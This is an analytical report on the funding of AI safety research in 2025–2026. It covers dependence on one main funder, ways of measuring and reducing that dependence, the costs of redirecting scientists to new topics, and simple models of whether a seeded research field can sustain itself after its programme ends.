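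Good Ventures' withdrawals may also have deterred some people from starting work on unpopular subjects. Habryka described researchers becoming wary of subjects that Good Ventures might dislike, and Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had an unintended chilling effect. Grant records do not show how many people chose a safer subject before applying.

The Long-Term Future Fund could provide better evidence. In 2023 its managers turned down applicants they wanted to support, mainly because they lacked the money. The fund could check what share of these people still work on AI safety, and compare it with the share among applicants of similar quality who received grants before the shortage.

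## Dependence on one funder: how to measure it and what reduces it

FTX's collapse and Good Ventures' withdrawals did the most harm to groups that got much of their money from one donor. AI safety as a whole has a similar weakness, because Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025 and will probably supply more than half in 2026.

### Who pays

The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Most of the 2026 figures are plans or estimates.

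| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis for the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | its stated plans |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns part of OpenAI | none | $250m | estimate, starting from $130m of grants in preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises donors | $60m | $200m | target on a hiring page, since removed |
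| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | not listed | $100m | plan in a job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons, a joint fund launched in 2026 | none | $45m | forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | private communication |
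| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m | mostly estimates |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | |

Coefficient Giving's share is 72% in 2025 and 54% in 2026, but both figures are rough. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical safety, security and building the field, which would make its 2025 share 69%. The OpenAI Foundation is the largest uncertainty for 2026, because by November it had not published a list of its AI grants. Excluding the foundation's $250 million would raise Coefficient's share to 62%. The table also counts some money twice, such as Coefficient's grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own.

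The result also depends on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put philanthropic spending on climate in 2023 at $9–15 billion, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024. Coefficient's $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building that year would be 22–37% of this, though the larger total probably includes policy work that the $168 million leaves out.

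Government money is harder to add up, because Manifund's table covers only private funders. ARIA's £59 million, spread evenly over 2024 to 2027, comes to about £15 million a year, or roughly 1% of the table's total for 2026. The UK AI Security Institute also pays its own researchers. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each for a year of research through the AI Forge programme.

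### Gifts from AI company staff

Much larger sums may come from employees of AI companies. Anthropic went public in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. About half its staff pledge shares to charity through a company matching scheme, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff.

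UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate, based on Anthropic's stock-market filing. Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September. At about $95 a share, the company's contribution could be worth about $53 billion, and the staff's own pledges about $23 billion. The rest of the $156 billion is a fund that Anthropic will control. Its seven founders have also promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. KSL also cites Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who roughly estimated intended giving at $37 billion a year or more, based on the valuations of leading American AI companies.

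These estimates cover every cause, including global health and animal welfare. If 1% of the $76 billion in staff pledges and company matches reached AI safety in a year, that would be $760 million, about three-quarters of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price may fall before then. New donors had also been slow to appear. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that every big funder except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

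### Three measures of dependence

Suppose a research organisation spends $1.5 million a year. One funder pays 80% of this and two others pay 10% each. It also has $750,000 in reserve.

- **Largest share:** the fraction of income from the biggest funder, here 0.8.
- **Concentration index:** the sum of the squares of all the shares, here 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. It is 1 for a single funder and 0.33 for three equal ones.
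- **Runway after a loss:** how long the organisation can continue at its present size if its main funder leaves. This is the reserve divided by the gap between spending and remaining income, or 0.75 / (1.5 − 0.3) = 0.625 years, which is 7.5 months.

The third measure is the most useful to staff because they can compare it with the time needed to replace the money. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its main round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. If a new grant takes six months, the organisation has six weeks to spare, so it must apply almost as soon as it hears the news. Faster funders may not give enough. BlueDot decides on career grants of up to $200,000 in 12 days on average, but $200,000 would replace only two months of the lost income.

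The concentration index calculated from Manifund's table falls from 0.54 in 2025 to 0.33 in 2026. The field would then be about as concentrated as one with three equal funders. This improvement depends heavily on money that funders have only said they hope to give.

### Why counting funders can mislead

All three measures treat each funder as independent, but two funders may draw on the same person's money. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn as donors on its *Support us* page, although Tallinn was the fund's only donor until 2026. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, joined him that year and is paying $29 million of the fund's main 2026 round. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons. An organisation with grants from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons could therefore have three funders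 but depend mainly on two people.

If one of the small funders in the example draws on the main funder's fortune, the largest share rises to 0.9 and the index to 0.82. If both small funders do, the runway after a loss falls to six months, which leaves the organisation no time to spare.

A long list of funders can also hide how unequal their contributions are. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of the research organisation FAR.AI, including Coefficient. Coefficient's grant record, copied by Longterm Wiki (2026), shows a grant of $28,675,000 over three years. If that grant is part of the $30 million, Coefficient supplied up to about 95% of it.

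Donors with separate fortunes may still follow the same advice. Coefficient advises over 20 individual AI safety donors and sometimes puts donors in touch with Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. JueYan Zhang, who heads the Tactical Opportunities Fund, also advises the science funder Schmidt Sciences on AI safety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient has opened its own funds to outside donors. If many Anthropic employees give through these advisers and funds, the field will have hundreds more donors but hardly any more people deciding which research to support.

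Finally, several funders' wealth depends on AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025. Macroscopic also bought Anthropic shares. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in autumn 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. A crash in AI shares could make all of these funders poorer at once. But they will be richest if AI companies do well, which may be when safety research is most urgent.

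### Effects on the research

A researcher who needs one funder's approval has good reason to choose projects that the funder likes. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that "nonprofits tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is." Ryan Kidd had a similar worry about PIBBSS, though its organisers had research reasons for changing direction.

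This can happen without any instructions from the funder. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to propose bigger plans, and is proud of having done so. This is often good for the grantees, but a group that has tripled its staff at a funder's suggestion will find it much harder to refuse the funder's next suggestion.

When a field depends on one funder, that funder's mistakes can also affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admitted that it was slow to recognize that AI progress had made technical safety work more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of this work.

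Dependence can make researchers reluctant to criticise their funder or to say anything that might embarrass it. This is hard to document, because people who keep quiet leave no record. But funders sometimes act on what people say in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth, citing public statements that it considered contrary to its values. He had already received a smaller grant. Other grantees could conclude that it is safer to say less, especially if they have nowhere else to apply. However, the case does not show that the fund punishes criticism of itself, and a funder may reasonably refuse to support someone whose statements it objects to.

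### One patient funder or five cautious ones

Having more funders also has drawbacks. Each wants applications and reports, and a project that will have no results for four years has to satisfy all of them. CIFAR renewed its neural-network programme four years before the result that made the field popular. Five funders who each wanted evidence of progress might not have kept funding it that long.

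Having more funders makes an organisation less likely to lose all its funding but more likely to lose some of it. Suppose it has five equal funders, and each independently has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all five remain after three years is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, so it will probably have to make cuts or look for new money. With a single funder who is just as likely to leave, it has a 73% chance of keeping all its funding for three years but a 27% chance of losing everything, compared with about 0.15% with five.

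On average, 73% of the original income remains in both cases. So a single funder is better only if it is less likely to leave than the others, or supports valuable work that they would refuse. The second condition is plausible for an unpopular agenda, since cautious funders may not support it at all. But the researchers need a written promise of several years' funding, because a funder that seems patient can change its mind. Without that promise, five smaller grants are probably safer.

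### What reduces dependence

Some remedies change the figures for the invented organisation directly:

| Change | Largest share | Index | Runway after losing the main funder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | 0.66 | 7.5 months |
| Main funder pays half, two others a quarter each | 0.50 | 0.38 | 12 months |
| Reserve grows to $1.2m | 0.80 | 0.66 | 12 months |
| Universities take over $300,000 of salaries that the main funder paid | 0.75 | 0.59 | 10 months |

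**Matching pledges** can lead to the outcome in the second row. Coefficient Giving wrote that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can bring in roughly one more from Good Ventures. It has also sometimes offered formal one-for-one matches. Tallinn made his $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons conditional on $10 million from other funders, and the fund now expects to distribute about $45 million. The condition may have helped, but some of the other funders might have given anyway. A strict match can also reduce an organisation's income. If the invented organisation's other donors stayed at $300,000 and the main funder agreed only to match them, its income would fall from $1.5 million to $600,000.

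**Multi-year grants** give people time to plan but don't reduce concentration. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they resist, and $68 million over three years for Epoch. The Epoch grant averages about $23 million a year, while the two Survival and Flourishing Fund grants that Epoch lists for 2026 total $646,000, or about 3% of that. Epoch has more security until the grant ends, but it will then have a much larger budget to replace. Coefficient expects many new donors and wants organisations to be big enough to use their money well. If few donors arrive, or they arrive late, the organisations Coefficient has helped to expand will depend on it even more.

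**Reserves** are the simplest protection, and they work whatever the reason the funding is lost. To survive a year without its main funder, the invented organisation needs $1.2 million, which is 80% of its annual budget. Few groups on small grants can save that much, since their donors usually want the money spent on research. Reserves also protect only against a loss of money. MIRI, for example, closed its agent foundations team when it had enough money for two years.

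**Regranting** spreads the decisions among several people. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* uses Timaeus as its main example, because four regrantors paid for its start. Manifund was raising money and chose a success, but the case shows that a few people with small budgets can start an agenda. Regranting is still tiny, and Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million in total, an average of about $15,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something similar on a larger scale, with about 40 people who can approve grants from a combined budget of around $20 million. More people have a say, but the money still comes from the same one or two donors. Astralis does the opposite, with many donors and one team choosing the grants.

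**University posts** protect researchers better than they protect organisations. A professor, such as Daniel Murfet at Melbourne, still has a salary while funders decide. Schmidt Sciences, for example, closed a call for AI safety proposals on 17 May 2026 and planned to decide that summer, but had announced no awards by November. The disadvantages are teaching duties and, for junior researchers, pressure to publish on subjects that a hiring committee will recognise.

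**Government co-funding** provides money that doesn't depend on the price of AI shares. It can also attract other donors, as it did for the Alignment Project. But governments change their priorities too, as when ARIA redirected Safeguarded AI. They may also restrict who can apply. AI Forge is open only to American universities, so it doesn't help most of the small non-profits that depend on Coefficient.

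**Endowments** come closest to ending dependence, but they are expensive. At a 4% return, funding $1.5 million of research a year would take $37.5 million, or 25 years of spending in advance. A donor who expects transformative AI within a few years has little reason to lock up so much money. Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more to organisations now than in two years, because they need time to hire and expand. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's new fund have assets on the scale of the largest endowments, but each depends on the shares of one AI company. A fund that sold some of those shares and bought other investments could give research groups steadier support.

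## Recruitment, money and time: the cases compared

Secure funding keeps a subfield going only if its members stay or others replace them. The programmes' recruits ranged from students on a three-week course to professors whom CIFAR has supported for many years.

| Programme | Years | Money | Recruits | Drawn from | Funders | Posts outside the programme | State in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
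| CIFAR, neural networks | 2004– | unknown | at least 11 early members | people already in the subfield | at least 2 | very many | subfield popular, programme still running |
| Sloan, indoor microbes | 2004–2019 | $51m | about 400 authors | microbiology, building science | 1 main | some, number unknown | probably self-sustaining |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | 2024–2027 | £59m budget | 22 theory projects, 6 social and legal teams, others | mathematics, computer science, law | 1 | many theorists have one | new teams work on cybersecurity |
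| PIBBSS | 2021– | about $2.2m in known grants, up to $1m more conditional | over 73 | physics, brain science, philosophy, law | at least 4 | some, number unknown | expanding |
| Timaeus, singular learning theory | 2023–2026 | roughly $3.3m to 2025 | up to 12 staff | a mathematician, his students, other newcomers | at least 6 | a few, number unknown | part of Resolution, which has one funder |
| MIRI, agent foundations | 2013–2024 | unknown | unknown | computer science, programming | several | very few | team closed, small groups continue |
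| Iliad | 2024– | unknown | about 68 on its first three courses | mathematics, physics | unknown | unknown | expanding |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 2021– | $15m commitment | 30 doctoral fellows, at least 21 research grants | universities | 1 until 2024 | some, number unknown | other funders arriving |
| Alignment Project | 2025– | over £27m | 60 projects | economics, physics, computer science, AI safety | 16 | nearly all | leaders gone, second round unlikely |

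The column for outside posts has the weakest data, although such posts are some of the best evidence that a subfield could continue on its own. Nobody seems to have counted the people who work on any of these agendas without money from a seeding programme. Recruit numbers are also hard to compare, because Iliad's figure includes everyone who took a short course, while Timaeus's includes only staff.

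Dividing the money by the number of recruits would therefore be misleading. The cost of a year's work is a fairer comparison. At PIBBSS's estimate of $30,000 for three months, a fellow costs $120,000 a year. Timaeus had between $210,000 and $310,000 for each member of staff in 2025, depending on whether it had 12 or 8 people. The Cooperative AI Foundation pays a doctoral fellow at most $40,000 a year, but the fellow's university provides the supervisor, and the fellow is still learning to do research.

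### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

ARIA and the Alignment Project offered established specialists money to work on something new. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) used applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. For each call for applications, Myers knew how much money was on offer, how similar the topic was to each scientist's earlier work, and who applied. He could then estimate how much extra money would make up for an unfamiliar topic by looking at whether scientists passed up larger calls for smaller ones closer to their own work.

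Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that it takes roughly $4 million to change what a scientist studies by 30%, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract is in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave a figure of an extra $1 million a year for a change he described as qualitatively small. Similarity mattered much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

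The Alignment Project's average grant was about £450,000, roughly a seventh of Myers's $4 million, and ARIA's average theory project received even less in its first year. Yet the Alignment Project had more than 800 applications. One reason may be that both funders wrote their questions in the language of other disciplines, which made the change of direction smaller. Theorists also have no laboratory to re-equip, so Myers's figure, which comes from biomedical research, probably overstates what they need. Many of the recruits may also have hardly changed direction.

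Myers also checked whether the grants changed what people published. He compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Newer studies give even less reason to think that a grant alone changes what someone researches. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, studied targeted calls by a Swedish foundation. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than similar scientists who had not applied, but rejected applicants moved about as far as the winners. Preparing a proposal may have interested applicants in the topic, or they may already have been moving towards it. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have fully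 separated these explanations. If preparing a proposal does create interest, the Alignment Project may have recruited some of the 740 or more applicants it turned down.

RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* compared targeted and open grants in Norway and Switzerland, and found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger changes of topic. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the researchers' work as a whole changed much less. A category theorist could likewise write two papers for ARIA and otherwise carry on as before, so evaluations of these programmes should cover everything the recruits publish.

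A funder could avoid the problem by supporting people who already work on the agenda. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites earlier research that found this to be the most effective way to promote a topic, and its own results suggest that research has less impact when scientists move away from familiar areas. CIFAR and Timaeus's first donors both backed people who were already committed. But if an agenda has only three researchers, a funder will soon run out of such people to support.

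Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let a laboratory change its focus. PIBBSS's fellowship is close to such a grant for individuals, giving them three months to find out whether their knowledge is useful in AI safety.

### Students, senior academics and whole teams

Students have less to give up than professors, but changing subject still puts them at a disadvantage. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed 171,347 doctoral applications to a large public research university. Over a third of the applicants wanted to change subject. The average change lowered their chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Those who changed subject and enrolled also took longer to graduate, though they published about as much as other students and were cited about as often.

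Having a referee who published in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admission penalty. The result was not statistically significant on the study's main measure, but it was on two others. If the effect is real, mentors at PIBBSS and Iliad who publish in the field a newcomer wants to enter could help just by writing a reference.

Senior academics can change subject with less risk to their careers. In biomedical research, specialists' papers attract more citations, but *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that this advantage shrinks as researchers gain experience. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* finds that highly productive scientists switch topics less than others in the first 12 years of their careers, and more afterwards. Successful scientists may have more freedom to switch, so this does not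 show that switching makes anyone productive.

Job security also affects what a long grant achieves. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics how hypothetical grants would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on the other academics. The Cooperative AI Foundation's doctoral fellowships and the two-year posts at the Fields Institute are generous by the standards of AI safety, but their holders will need another job afterwards, so they may choose less risky projects than the funders hoped.

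A professor who can join an agenda without risking their career can leave it just as easily, which may be why the changes Myers measured faded. MIRI's researchers had much less to fall back on, but when their team closed they planned to continue the same work independently. Their plans probably had more to do with their commitment than with the form of their employment.

Recruiting a whole team avoids some of these problems. Timaeus began with a senior mathematician and collaborators who included five doctoral students from his university, so newcomers had a supervisor and people to work with. If an agenda needs a critical number of researchers, a team can also reach it at once. But a team may also leave together, as several of the Alignment Project's leaders did.

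### How long support lasted, and how far the agendas changed

CIFAR and Sloan supported their subfields for much longer than any newer programme has existed. Their support also lasted well beyond the four to five years it took for the effect of a single NIH grant to fade. Long support may be necessary, but it clearly isn't enough, since MIRI supported agent foundations for 11 years and the subfield still had few jobs at the end.

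A programme can last much longer than the support it offers each person. ARIA planned a four-year programme, but its first theory grants lasted about a year. PIBBSS has run since 2021, but its standard fellowship still lasts three months. Only the Cooperative AI Foundation has regularly offered newcomers as much as three years of support.

ARIA changed its aims most, moving from limits on powerful AI to secure software in less than two years. Timaeus and PIBBSS made smaller changes in response to their research results, and the Cooperative AI Foundation mostly kept its aims.

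The effect on researchers depended on who decided to change course. Timaeus's researchers revised their own ideas and could keep using what they knew. When ARIA's director and MIRI's leaders lost confidence in a plan, some people lost the work they had been recruited to do or had hoped to do. A programme run by a few people can change course before it wastes much money, but that also makes it a risky basis for a career.

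### Scientific fields as epidemics

The size of a field also depends on how many people its own members attract. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, treated a new idea like an infection. Their model has four groups:

- susceptible people, who might take up the subject;
- exposed people, who are learning it;
- infected people, who publish on it;
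- recovered people, who have stopped.

The recruitment rate is how fast new susceptible people arrive. It was about 159 people a year in research on cosmic strings, possible relics of the early universe, and 469 a year for prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease. In cosmological inflation, a theory of how the early universe expanded, recruitment was proportional to the size of the community, at about 7% a year. The rates for carbon nanotubes and quantum computing are less reliable, because the text gives 40–50% a year but the table of estimates gives 4% and 103%.

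People in the susceptible group join the field through contact with people who already publish on the subject, so Bettencourt and colleagues also estimated the reproductive number, R₀, which is how many people one active researcher brings in before stopping. A typical author on cosmic strings published on them for about seven months and brought in people at a rate of 4.45 a year, which gives an R₀ of about 2.6. Across the six fields, R₀ ranged from 1.9 for prions to 64 for inflation. Learning a subject took between 1.4 and 5 years.

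The curves fit the data well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the model has nine adjustable numbers and the data are running totals of everyone who has ever published, which cannot fall. All six fields had also grown, so the study gives no estimate of R₀ for a field that failed.

Quantum computing grew slowly for over 20 years. The model fitted its growth best with recruitment starting only in 1990. New algorithms in the mid-1990s then showed what a quantum computer might do. This resembles neural networks, where most newcomers arrived after a striking result. *Social Dynamics of Science* (Kaur, Milojevic and colleagues, 2013) reported that no quantitative model could yet test competing theories about how much collaboration and outside events such as discoveries each contribute to new disciplines. A seeding programme can fund collaboration but can't control when discoveries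 happen.

### When can a programme stop?

A much simpler model shows what a programme has to change before it ends. This is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any of the cases. If a field has N people this year, next year it will have

N(1 − e + b) + p

where e is the share who leave, b is the number of newcomers each member brings in without the programme's help, and p is the number the programme recruits.

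Suppose that each year 20% of members leave, every ten members bring in one newcomer, and the programme recruits ten people. The field settles at 100 people, because at that size 20 leave each year, members bring in ten and the programme adds ten. Once the programme stops, the field shrinks by 10% a year and halves in about 6.6 years.

| e | b | p | While the programme runs | After it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
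| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | settles at 100 | halves in 6.6 years |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | settles at 200 | halves in 6.6 years |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 10 | settles at 200 | halves in 13.5 years |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | gains 10 people a year | keeps its size |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 10 | grows faster each year | grows by 5% a year |

Doubling the number of recruits and cutting the leaving rate from 20% to 15% each double the size of the field, but only the lower leaving rate also doubles the time it takes to halve. The field can sustain itself without the programme only if b, the number of people each member brings in per year, is at least as large as e, the leaving rate. This is equivalent to an R₀ of at least 1, since a member stays for an average of 1/e years and so brings in b/e people. R₀ is 0.5 in the first row and 1.25 in the last.

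The field also takes a long time to reach its full size. A programme that started with no one and matched the numbers in the first row would have 34 people after four years (the planned length of Safeguarded AI) and 79 after 15 years (the length of Sloan's programme).

In practice the leaving rate would probably jump when the programme stopped, because some members would lose their salaries. If half of the 100 left in the first year, the field would halve in about 2.7 years instead of 6.6. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) describes a similar response among American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China. As relations worsened, they found it much harder to get funding and tended to change topic. Those who changed topic lost less of their funding.

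### Who brings in newcomers, and who stays?

None of the programmes has published figures for e or b. Clay roughly estimated that 80% of former fellows were still in AI safety. If the average fellow had finished two years earlier, that would mean about 11% left each year. But many of those who stayed in AI safety may have changed agenda, so the rate of leaving a single agenda is probably higher.

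Supervisors with students, such as Jakob Foerster at Oxford, are the most plausible way to raise b. A tenured supervisor can take new students for decades and pay many of them from ordinary university funds. The Alignment Project and Resolution, by contrast, mostly leave training to others.

Lists of open problems, free courses and public software help people who have no such supervisor. Timaeus offered all of these, and somebody outside the group later built the kind of detector it had planned. ARIA's open licences could also help such people if someone maintains the tools. MIRI's years of secrecy probably hindered outsiders, who could not take up problems they had never seen.

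Newcomers also need jobs. Iliad could train hundreds of mathematicians a year, but they won't stay in agent foundations if only a few small groups can pay them. In the model, they would count towards p for a month and then towards e.

Notice before a grant ends probably keeps e lower, because people have time to find other money. The BioBE Center had two years' notice, while grantees of the FTX Future Fund had almost none. Regular contact may help too, though the evidence is thinner. One test would be to compare how many of ARIA's theorists and of the Alignment Project's more isolated grantees still publish on their agenda in 2029, although the two groups also differ in subject and funding.

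### If AI progress overtakes the agenda

An agenda can also become obsolete before its recruits have finished learning it. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that an agenda has a 15% chance of becoming obsolete each year. Someone who needs 1.4 years to learn the subject has about an 80% chance of finishing in time, and someone who needs five years has a 44% chance. The agenda would have only a 9% chance of remaining useful for all 15 years of a programme as long as Sloan's.

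ARIA cancelled its £18 million award because it expected AI to do much of the work, whereas MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because they expected the danger to arrive before the research could help.

Other agendas, such as formal verification and research on bargaining between AI agents, have become more useful as AI has improved. Unpopular agendas therefore don't all become obsolete at the same rate. A funder has to ask which AI capabilities each one depends on and what would make it pointless.

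If time is short, specialists and existing teams have an advantage over students because they can start at once. Whether the subfield can sustain itself also matters less. In the first row of the table, the field would still have 59 people, including newcomers, five years after the programme stopped if the leaving rate did not rise. A funder who thinks the next five years are decisive could reasonably accept that decline and spend the money on getting more people to work now. But if AI advances more slowly than expected, the agenda will be short of researchers because no students were trained.
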